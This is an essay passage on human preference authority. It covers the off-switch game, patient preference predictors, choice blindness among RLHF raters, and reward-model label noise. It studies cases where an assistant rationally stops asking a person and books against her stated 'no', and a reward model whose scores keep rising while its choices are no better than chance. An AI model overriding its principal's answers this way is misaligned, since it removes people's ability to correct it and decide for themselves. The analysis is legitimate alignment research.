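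The two positions are closer than the titles of the arguments suggest. Even the commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, who does not find the problem very compelling, accepts that uncertainty about preferences matters only while there is still something to learn. The defender has shown that losing the incentive to consult is harmless if the AI has learned correctly. Christiano wants protection in case it hasn't, and the hotel calculation provides none. An assistant that wrongly narrows the range to between 5 and 15 will stop consulting Ruth just as readily as one that narrows it correctly.

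### Two more reasons why an assistant might not defer

Neth argues that an AI might fail to defer even while it is still uncertain. His first reason is that it might not value learning. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some reasonable alternatives to maximizing expected utility give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which can lead an agent to avoid information because it might be misleading. Others do without precise probabilities and can have a similar effect. Following the rules of probability exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for the chance that it will revise its beliefs incorrectly. Neth points out that even a small chance of this can make it rational to turn down free information in some situations.

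His second reason is that the person's answer may not reflect what she wants. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose the assistant now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Ruth. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always reliable. An error rate above about 1.2% makes asking worse than booking.

At an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying is worth about 39.7. Asking and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel no matter what Ruth said. After a "no", it would think there was an 84% chance that she didn't want the hotel. But an unwanted booking leaves her worse off by only 5 on average, while missing a hotel she wants leaves her worse off by 45, so booking has a positive expected value. Neth concludes that wanting to learn from a person is different from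 deferring to her.

This result is less alarming if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. An assistant with good evidence that Ruth nearly always loves such hotels may be right to suspect she has clicked the wrong button. But Neth observes that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If the assistant's willingness to listen depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

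### What is left for the person to do

Ruth has constitutive authority because her attitude makes the answer correct, however much the assistant learns. Wängberg and colleagues write that the human knows her utility function "by definition". This authority survives perfect prediction, but it requires only that Ruth have the attitude, so the assistant need not ask her. The hotel calculation already assumed that the booking was worth exactly what Ruth's preferences made it worth, and the highest error rate at which she was worth asking still fell from 31% to 4%.

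The user may not yet prefer either hotel. When raters compare answers for RLHF, developers usually make them pick one, even if they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose will look irrational to the AI, because she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. In the hotel game, the assistant would treat her reversals as errors and conclude that she was less worth asking. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that the options are incomparable. If she then made up her mind, she would be constructing a preference. The assistant might predict her answer to each wording of the question, but if those answers differed, the predictions wouldn't show which hotel she wants.

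Ruth can also change her mind. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preferences may differ from round to round, while the assistant sees only her actions. Such an assistant may always have more to learn. But the model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so it leaves out changes that the assistant causes.

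Even when Ruth's preferences are settled, someone has to check that the assistant has them right. If the range from −5 to 25 is accurate, she should reject about one proposal in six. If the assistant asks her about a random sample of bookings and she rejects two in five, she either makes many mistakes or likes expensive hotels much less often than the assistant thinks. The assistant has no reason of its own to run this test, because it calculates the value of asking from the beliefs that the test might overturn.

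The assistant's developer might have a reason to make it ask. Suppose Ruth errs 10% of the time. Asking loses 0.7 per booking if the narrow range is right, but gains 5.4 if the range is really −40 to 60. A developer who thinks the wider range is more than about 11% likely should therefore make the assistant ask, even though the assistant calculates that asking wastes Ruth's time. A long enough record of correct predictions would bring that probability below 11%, and the assistant could then ask less often.

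Ruth may also simply want to choose her own hotels, and an assistance game can include this in the payoff. If the assistant is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to her and she errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 9 plus the value she places on choosing, so it should ask if that value is more than 1. But the assistant has to predict this preference too, and if Ruth valued choosing at only 0.5, it would book without her. A right to decide doesn't depend on how much she enjoys using it. If the choice of hotel is hers to make, the assistant should leave it to her even when it knows which one she will pick.

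## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to act for patients who, unlike Ruth in the hotel example, can no longer be asked what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home, leaving her with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

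In many countries the guiding rule is substituted judgment, under which whoever decides for S is to make the choice she would make if she could. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order for such decisions. Doctors and relatives first look for wishes the patient expressed while she was competent. If she expressed none, they try to work out her presumed wishes. If they know nothing about her values either, they do what would benefit her most.

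Under substituted judgment, S keeps her constitutive authority, because the right choice is still the one that fits her attitudes, not her husband's or her doctors'. But she can't supply new evidence about those attitudes, so someone else has to, and the people who love her may not be very good at it.

### How often relatives are right

Because researchers can't ask unconscious patients, they test relatives on imagined situations. They might ask a competent person whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma for months, and separately ask her husband to guess her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a 2006 review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates were right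 about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

The review also found, surprisingly, that discussing treatment beforehand didn't help, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on patients with cognitive impairment, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. Across the studies in the dementia review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

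### Predicting from similar people and from the patient's own records

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could make the comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (They suspect that these scenarios were easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.)

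Such a rule works because many people want the same thing. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right about 75% of them and wrong about the rest. Some husbands may recognize that their wives are exceptions, but husbands as a group will be no more accurate than the rule if just as many misjudge wives who hold the common view.

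In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Its designers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record their age, gender, religion, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined that the estimate could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, settle the matter unless a relative objected, or settle the matter unless there were compelling reasons to think that the estimate went against the patient's values.

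Critics replied that even a correct guess based on S's age and sex would fail to respect her, because the decision would not rest on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor to meet this objection. They would further train a large language model on S's emails, social media posts, health records and, ideally, her past answers to questions about treatment. Relatives and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what S would want. It might predict that she would choose to continue tube feeding even if most women of her age and background would not. It would also estimate how strong her preference was and how far she would want her family involved.

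### How well the predictors do

The closest thing to a working system is the prototype in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025), built from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging. Three models predicted whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a patient's health records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, on average, for people outside its training data.

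This figure is only slightly higher than the 68% for surrogates in the earlier review, but the two come from different questions put to different people, so the comparison within the Swiss study is more informative. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the paper, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58%. Some partners said they didn't know, and if those answers counted as errors, the partners who guessed were right more often than that. The episode also reports that characteristics such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their stated values did. If so, much of the prototype's accuracy comes from the kind of information that critics of Rid and Wendler found disrespectful.

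In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict a person's choices from their earlier choices alone. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then leveled off.

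In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite a higher figure from a simulation by Park and colleagues. Language models were given interviews with about 1,000 people and predicted how those people would answer survey questions. The models scored about 85%, which is their accuracy divided by the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. Their raw accuracy was therefore lower. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and a model correctly predicts 68% of their original answers, the model scores 68/80, or 85%.

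More recent work on digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people would, suggests that such averages can hide weak knowledge of individuals. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that twins built on several models averaged 67.8% to 72.0% accuracy over 17 tasks. But on single questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was mostly below 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On about half of the tasks, the correlation was no better than chance. A twin that always gives the typical answer will be right about most people, but it can't identify those who differ.

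The twins also showed less omission bias, the tendency to prefer a risk from doing nothing to a smaller risk from acting, than the people they imitated. In a well-known test of this bias, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. For the five models whose rates Zhang and Ma list, the twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Even if a doctor found the twins' answers wiser, they would be mistakes under substituted judgment, because the twins would be consenting for many people who would have said no.

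In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models often predicted scores near the average for people whose scores were very high or very low. They tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on a personality questionnaire rather than treatment decisions, so newer systems with better data may do much better. The errors on extreme scores still matter, because patients with unusual wishes would gain most from a personalized predictor.

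### People's own answers as the standard

All of these tests score predictions against what people themselves say. The surrogate studies compared relatives' guesses with patients' answers, Starke and colleagues compared their models' predictions with participants' answers, and Zhang and Ma call humans the "pragmatic gold standard". The Swiss models beat the partners only by agreeing more often with the participants. A good predictor can therefore have more evidential authority than a patient's husband, but the patient keeps constitutive authority.

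The recorded answers are an imperfect standard. S's relatives need to know what she would choose in her present condition, but the studies record what healthy or at least competent people think they would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses the objection that people can't reliably anticipate how they will feel until they are in the situation. A model trained and tested on such forecasts may reproduce people's mistakes about themselves and still be scored as accurate. The paper suggests adding data on how similar people actually responded once they were in the situation, compared with what they had expected.

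Some answers also depend on mistaken facts. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it.

In their reply, Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She may never recover, and if she does, the illness may have changed what she wants. But relatives' judgments are just as hard to verify, so Earp and colleagues propose comparing the available methods instead of demanding certainty from one of them. Researchers could test predictors on competent people, and could also study patients who are about to lose capacity and, where possible, ask them again after they recover.

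### When a prediction beats a person's own statement

So far the predictor has competed with relatives. It could also outperform something the patient said herself. Suppose Ruth has a stable preference about CPR, but her answer to a yes-or-no question about it matches that preference only 90% of the time, because she is sometimes tired or misunderstands the question. Today's answer agrees with tomorrow's if both match her preference or both miss it:

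0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A predictor that was right about Ruth's preference would match her answer tomorrow 90% of the time, more often than her own statement today would. But it would do better only because it was right about her preference.

The same arithmetic shows how far the existing methods are from this point. If a predictor is right about people's stable preferences with probability *p*, the share of single answers it matches is

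0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

Applying this to the measured scores, and assuming that everyone answers as reliably as Ruth, gives the following:

| Source of the prediction | Matches a single recorded answer | Matches the stable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in the Swiss study | 58% | 60% |
| Surrogates in the 2006 review | 68% | 73% |
| Best Swiss model | 70.6% | 76% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 82% | 90% |
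| A predictor that knows the preference | 90% | 100% |

A predictor would have to match more than 82% of such answers to improve on one statement from Ruth, and none of the medical predictors has come close. Park and colleagues' score is also lower than it sounds, because their scale counts the rate of agreement with a person's own earlier answers as 100%. The predictor that always gave Ruth's actual preference would match 90% of her answers, which is about 110% on that scale (90/82). Even that score would not give it authority over her, since its advantage would come from leaving out her slips.

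Ruth could also leave out most of them. If a doctor asked her on three separate days and took the majority answer, that answer would match her preference 97% of the time and her next answer about 88% of the time. Most of the perfect predictor's advantage over her in the table comes from asking her only once.

### Patients who change their minds

The calculation assumes that Ruth's preference stays the same, but we can't tell from the retest figure alone whether it does. If people always stated their preferences correctly and 18% of them changed their minds overnight, their two answers would also agree 82% of the time. A predictor that knew everyone's preference today would then match only 82% of tomorrow's answers, no more than their own statements today would.

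Many seriously ill patients change their stated end-of-life preferences over time. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies and found that in ten of them at least half the patients changed their preferences. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable.

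Some of this instability may come from patients misreporting a preference that hasn't changed. A person with a fixed preference who reports it correctly 90% of the time will give the same answer on three occasions only 73% of the time, and the more often researchers ask, the more changes they will record. Murali and colleagues found that instability was associated with the number of assessments. But it also depended on patients' health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis, any of which could change the preference itself.

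Some preferences are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* covers frail older people who were asked up to three times over 24 weeks how important various goals were to them. The importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86% of them, and the importance of extending life for 61%. Since the same people answered both questions, general carelessness can't easily explain the difference. Extending life also drew more "don't know" answers than the other goals, so some participants may have been forming a new preference each time they were asked.

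A model trained on years of a patient's old messages may confidently predict wishes she no longer holds. Written instructions can also go out of date. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should spend less effort on recording preferences in advance and more on preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes. Such preparation would not help S, whose injury came without warning.

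### Reading the evidence or modeling the patient

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized language model is the wrong tool even for S. If her emails or posts include something directly relevant to the decision, such as a message telling a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family can read it. Training a model on it would only strip away the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and may express them in her voice, leading her family to mistake a statistical guess for her opinion.

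Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records. Her Patient Preference Retriever would find relevant statements, quote them word for word with their date and context, and sort them into those for and against a treatment. The patient's family and doctors would weigh the statements.

Reporting what a patient said seems better than simulating the patient's voice when the patient said something specific. But relevant evidence doesn't always answer the question. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was given 28 of a patient's choices and had to predict 20 different ones. Together, the 28 choices indicated how the patient weighed survival against cost and health limitations. Someone given them as a list would still have to work out what they implied, and might do it less well than the model.

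Marchegiani also requires that a prediction be based on the patient's own values. She imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Its prediction about S might be correct, but it wouldn't be based on her values. This is an objection to how the family would reach the decision, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false, because what S would want doesn't depend on how her family learns it. Earp and colleagues, who published their reply a month before Marchegiani's paper, say that it is unclear whether a model could understand a patient's reasons, and that people don't always arrive at their preferences by reasoning.

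Patients may also care who decides. If S would have wanted her husband to choose for her even if he made more mistakes, giving the decision to a more accurate predictor would go against her wishes. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 supported using predictors, provided that they made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they had decided based on the patient's best interests, not by guessing her choice. A major theme was that surrogates should control how the decision is made, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

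No hospital had put a patient preference predictor into routine use by October 2025, 18 years after the first proposal. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025), a review from that month, attributes this more to the predictors' design than to ethical concerns. It argues that developers have tried to imitate an advance directive, a document in which a person records her wishes about future care, and have ignored the setting, the time pressure and the relationships in which families and doctors decide.

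### When the patient can answer

Supporters of predictors don't propose using them to override a patient who can decide. Prince and colleagues, who include several of the personalized predictor's inventors, write that such a model would apply only once the patient has lost capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that if a patient with capacity refuses a heart transplant, operating anyway would ordinarily be wrong and might be assault, however much good it would do.

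A patient who refuses treatment is making a decision as well as supplying evidence of what she wants. Her refusal can therefore still matter even if a predictor knows her preference better than her latest statement reveals it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an assistant that knew enough about Ruth had no reason to ask her. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a directive commits herself, much as someone who signs a contract does more than show that she likes its terms, and a prediction that she would have signed doesn't bind her to anything.

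With current predictors, the evidence also favors the patient. Suppose a predictor as accurate as the best Swiss model predicts that Ruth would accept CPR, but she refuses it. On the assumptions behind the table, when a patient's answer and the prediction disagree in this way, the answer matches the patient's preference about 74% of the time. If the doctor explains the question again and Ruth gives the same answer, that rises to about 96%. The prediction gives the doctor a good reason to check that she understood, but no reason to overrule her. A perfect predictor would give him a stronger reason to check, but if Ruth still refused, the decision would be hers.

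Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that would let patients check their own predictors' output. While Ruth was still competent, a predictor could draft her advance directive, and she could correct it before signing. By signing, she would make the predictions her own decisions, provided she had read the draft closely enough to notice any errors.

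## Raters who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

A patient who checks a drafted directive may sign it without noticing that it misstates her wishes. Since 2005, psychologists have studied this kind of failure, which they call choice blindness, by secretly swapping the option a person picked for the one she rejected. Choice blindness seems to threaten the claim that people are the ground truth about their own wants, because someone who picks the beach and a minute later explains why she chose the hills may not have preferred either.

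### Faces and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only later, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

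Most people then explained a choice they had not made, in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the new face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original. One man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

People can also fail to notice when their moral opinions have been reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements and left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When people read out their answers and explained them, 69% accepted at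 least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just given. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but even those who chose the extreme ends of the scale missed nearly a third of the reversals.

### Swapped answers in an AI rating task

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the work that RLHF raters do. Fifty online workers each read 20 requests with two AI answers and picked the better one. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. After half of the choices, workers saw a single answer on a new page, were told they had selected it, and were asked why it was better. Four times per worker, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

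Of the 200 swaps, 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. AI raters, with manual checks, sorted the workers' explanations by the answer they matched:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
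| Reasons too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Another worker praised a detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was in the answer they had chosen but not in the one on the screen.

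Workers showed clear signs of having adopted the other answer in only about one swap in five. More often, they gave reasons for their original choice, perhaps from memory and without reading the new page closely. Nine workers who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

### Missing a swap and having no preference

A swap tests whether a person remembers which option she picked, and she can forget that without losing her preference. Suppose Ruth picks one hotel from each of 20 pairs and doesn't notice that the website has saved the wrong one from the twelfth pair. She might still make the same choice if she saw that pair again. Wu did not show workers the same pair twice, and lists such retests as future work.

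People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. The researchers then revealed the trick and gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs, on which they identified more than 80% of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Counting both stages, they reported 92% of the swaps. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, including those they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

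Some participants may have worked out the swaps only when they saw the sheet and recognized that they had been asked about the picture they liked less. If so, they still preferred the picture they had originally chosen. Photographs are probably easier to remember than paragraphs of AI text, so Wu's workers may have noticed fewer swaps than these figures suggest.

Some political preferences also seem to survive an undetected swap. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people in Argentina were less confident about swapped answers than about their real ones, even when they did not detect the swap. Hall and colleagues also hesitate to dismiss every opinion that fails the test, because that would mean that about half of Swedes had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day.

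The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on raters to catch mistakes in the record of what they chose, or assume that the reasons they write down are the ones that led to their choices. The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because the workers clicked before the swap and an ordinary rating website would have stored that click.

### AI judges and faulty labels

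Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, so Wu tested 15 models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then calmly replied as if it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The workers had a harder test, because each model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the models gave no reasons for their choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

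Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. None of the 15 models was among the strongest by late 2026, so current AI judges may give in less often. But a judge that never changes its choice may still be wrong about Ruth's taste every time.

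To test how faulty labels affect training, Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset after randomly reversing up to half of its labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap in a model with 2 billion parameters required reversing about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell much less than its score gap, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

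The formula behind reward models helps to explain the difference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.39. If a fault reverses 30% of the labels at random, A's share becomes

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and the score difference falls to about 0.49. The gap has shrunk by almost two-thirds, but A still has the higher score, so a test that only checks which answer wins will hardly register the change.

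When the fault reverses half of the labels, A's share is 50% whatever people preferred. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a request, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained on half-reversed labels picked no better than chance. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

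### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test of whether they have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use such tests to place raters' answers on a range. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no preference and respond only because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. Constructed preferences, in the middle, carry some information about what a person cares about but depend on what the question brings to mind, as when people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Genuine preferences, at the other end, persist over time and across wordings, fit a person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.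 Ghafouri and colleagues use a separate category for answers from raters who misread the task.

To check whether a person's answers are consistent, they propose repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing answers to different questions about the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgment.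 For example, the researchers classified the greeting case as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

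The reactor ratings differ from the ratings of "Hello" because at least one reactor rating is probably a mistake. Whether the instructions would endanger people is largely a question of fact, and a rater who fails to see that both requests are equally dangerous is a weak supervisor in the ordinary sense. An AI that understands reactors could correct her. But how dangerous a request must be before an assistant should refuse it is a value judgment that knowing more about reactors doesn't settle.

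Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five people, and the filter removed the less consistent half of all the raters. In their appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half. But 11 also flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half, so removing unreliable people can't be the whole explanation. Close verdicts can easily change when a panel has only five people.

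The filter also measured consistency across different prompts on one theme, not across repeats of the same prompt. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied among prompts picked at random. Suppose one rater gives 40 to a story about teasing a cat and 95 to one about torturing it, while another gives 95 to both. The first rater's scores vary more, but she may just consider teasing less harmful. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only them makes the verdicts stricter but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

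### The influence of whoever words the question

If the person who rated the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 had no preference about it, no correct score exists for an AI to know better than she does. A model that predicts 53, the average, might come closer to her next rating, but it wouldn't know better what she wants. She therefore lacks constitutive authority here, which requires an attitude, but that doesn't make her a weak supervisor. The AI could at most know that she has no view, or how she would answer under each wording.

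Someone with no preference between two answers may still have other preferences that bear on the choice. The worker who accepted the answer about Lucifer presumably wanted an accurate answer, and an AI could know better than the worker which of the two was accurate.

If someone constructs a preference while answering a question, the wording can decide the answer. Ruth might say "the beach" if asked where she would relax and "the hills" if asked where she would feel most alive. If she has no settled ranking of the two, the person who chooses the question decides where she goes on holiday.

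A new wording affects a group's average more when it moves people in the same direction. In PluriHarms, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between two versions of a question about reverse-engineering software, but the average only moved from 48 to 49 because the changes canceled out. The averages for the two reactor requests differed more, at 80 and 65.

Suppose there are two wordings, neither necessarily neutral, and 55% of raters prefer answer A under the first. If carelessness reverses 20% of all votes at random, A still wins with 53% (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45). But if the second wording moves 20% of A's supporters to B and nobody the other way, A gets 44% and loses, even though this changes only 11% of all votes.

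Developers can have this influence without meaning to. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that asking raters which answer best fits company policy invites them to think like the company. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive invites them to guess how others would react, and asking whether a system should be able to produce it invites them to decide. An AI that wrote the questions would have the same influence.

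### The rater and the person served

Even raters with firm preferences are usually not the people whose preferences matter. Ruth's own attitude determines whether she wants the beach. When a paid rater compares two replies to her request for holiday ideas, his click is only a prediction if it is used as a label for what she would like. The relatives who guessed what patients would choose made the same kind of prediction, but they knew the patients, whereas the rater has never met Ruth.

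One person's choice can be a poor predictor of a stranger's. Wu's workers picked the answer that the dataset marked as preferred only 56.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%. According to Wu, the dataset's raters and Anthropic's own researchers had agreed about 63% of the time. Many of the pairs are close and some of the clicks are careless, but people with different tastes would also disagree.

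The ground-truth claim therefore covers Ruth but not the rater, who can be a weak supervisor of what users want. The correct answer is what the users prefer, which doesn't depend on him, and an AI that has learned from millions of users may predict it better than he does. So overriding his guess can improve the data, unlike overriding a sincere label about his own taste.

One of the three roles Coyne distinguishes for raters is to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to check. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 system InstructGPT this way, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. A rater who disagrees is then wrong by the researchers' standard, even if users would side with the rater.

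Raters may also supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or they may have authority to settle a question on which reasonable people disagree, as a legislature does. Coyne doubts that a single rater has such authority, but thinks a random or representative group could have it if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. This authority is a right to decide and doesn't depend on the group knowing what each user wants. Coyne warns that a developer may present a system as reflecting independent judgments while keeping control of the outcome. For example, a developer that hires only raters who agree with it can't credibly say that the public made the choice.

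### Repeating questions, rewording them and allowing no answer

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The developer can use the repeats to identify people who answer almost at random, but not to distinguish a non-attitude from an unstable constructed preference. For more important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues would also reword 10–15% of the items. The rewording has to keep the meaning the same, so "Is this response accurate?" can't become "Is this response accurate and complete?" If the answers depend on the wording, the developer can revise the question or give the answers less weight.

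A rater can pass all these checks and still mislead the developer. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if users want comfort. Consistency is evidence that the rater has a preference or a fixed reading of the question, but the developer has to ask users to learn whether they share it.

Raters also need a way to say that they have no view. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty. This would keep some non-attitudes out of the training data. But a person who doesn't care which hotel she gets and a person torn between two hotels might both choose it, and only the second would gain much from more time to think.

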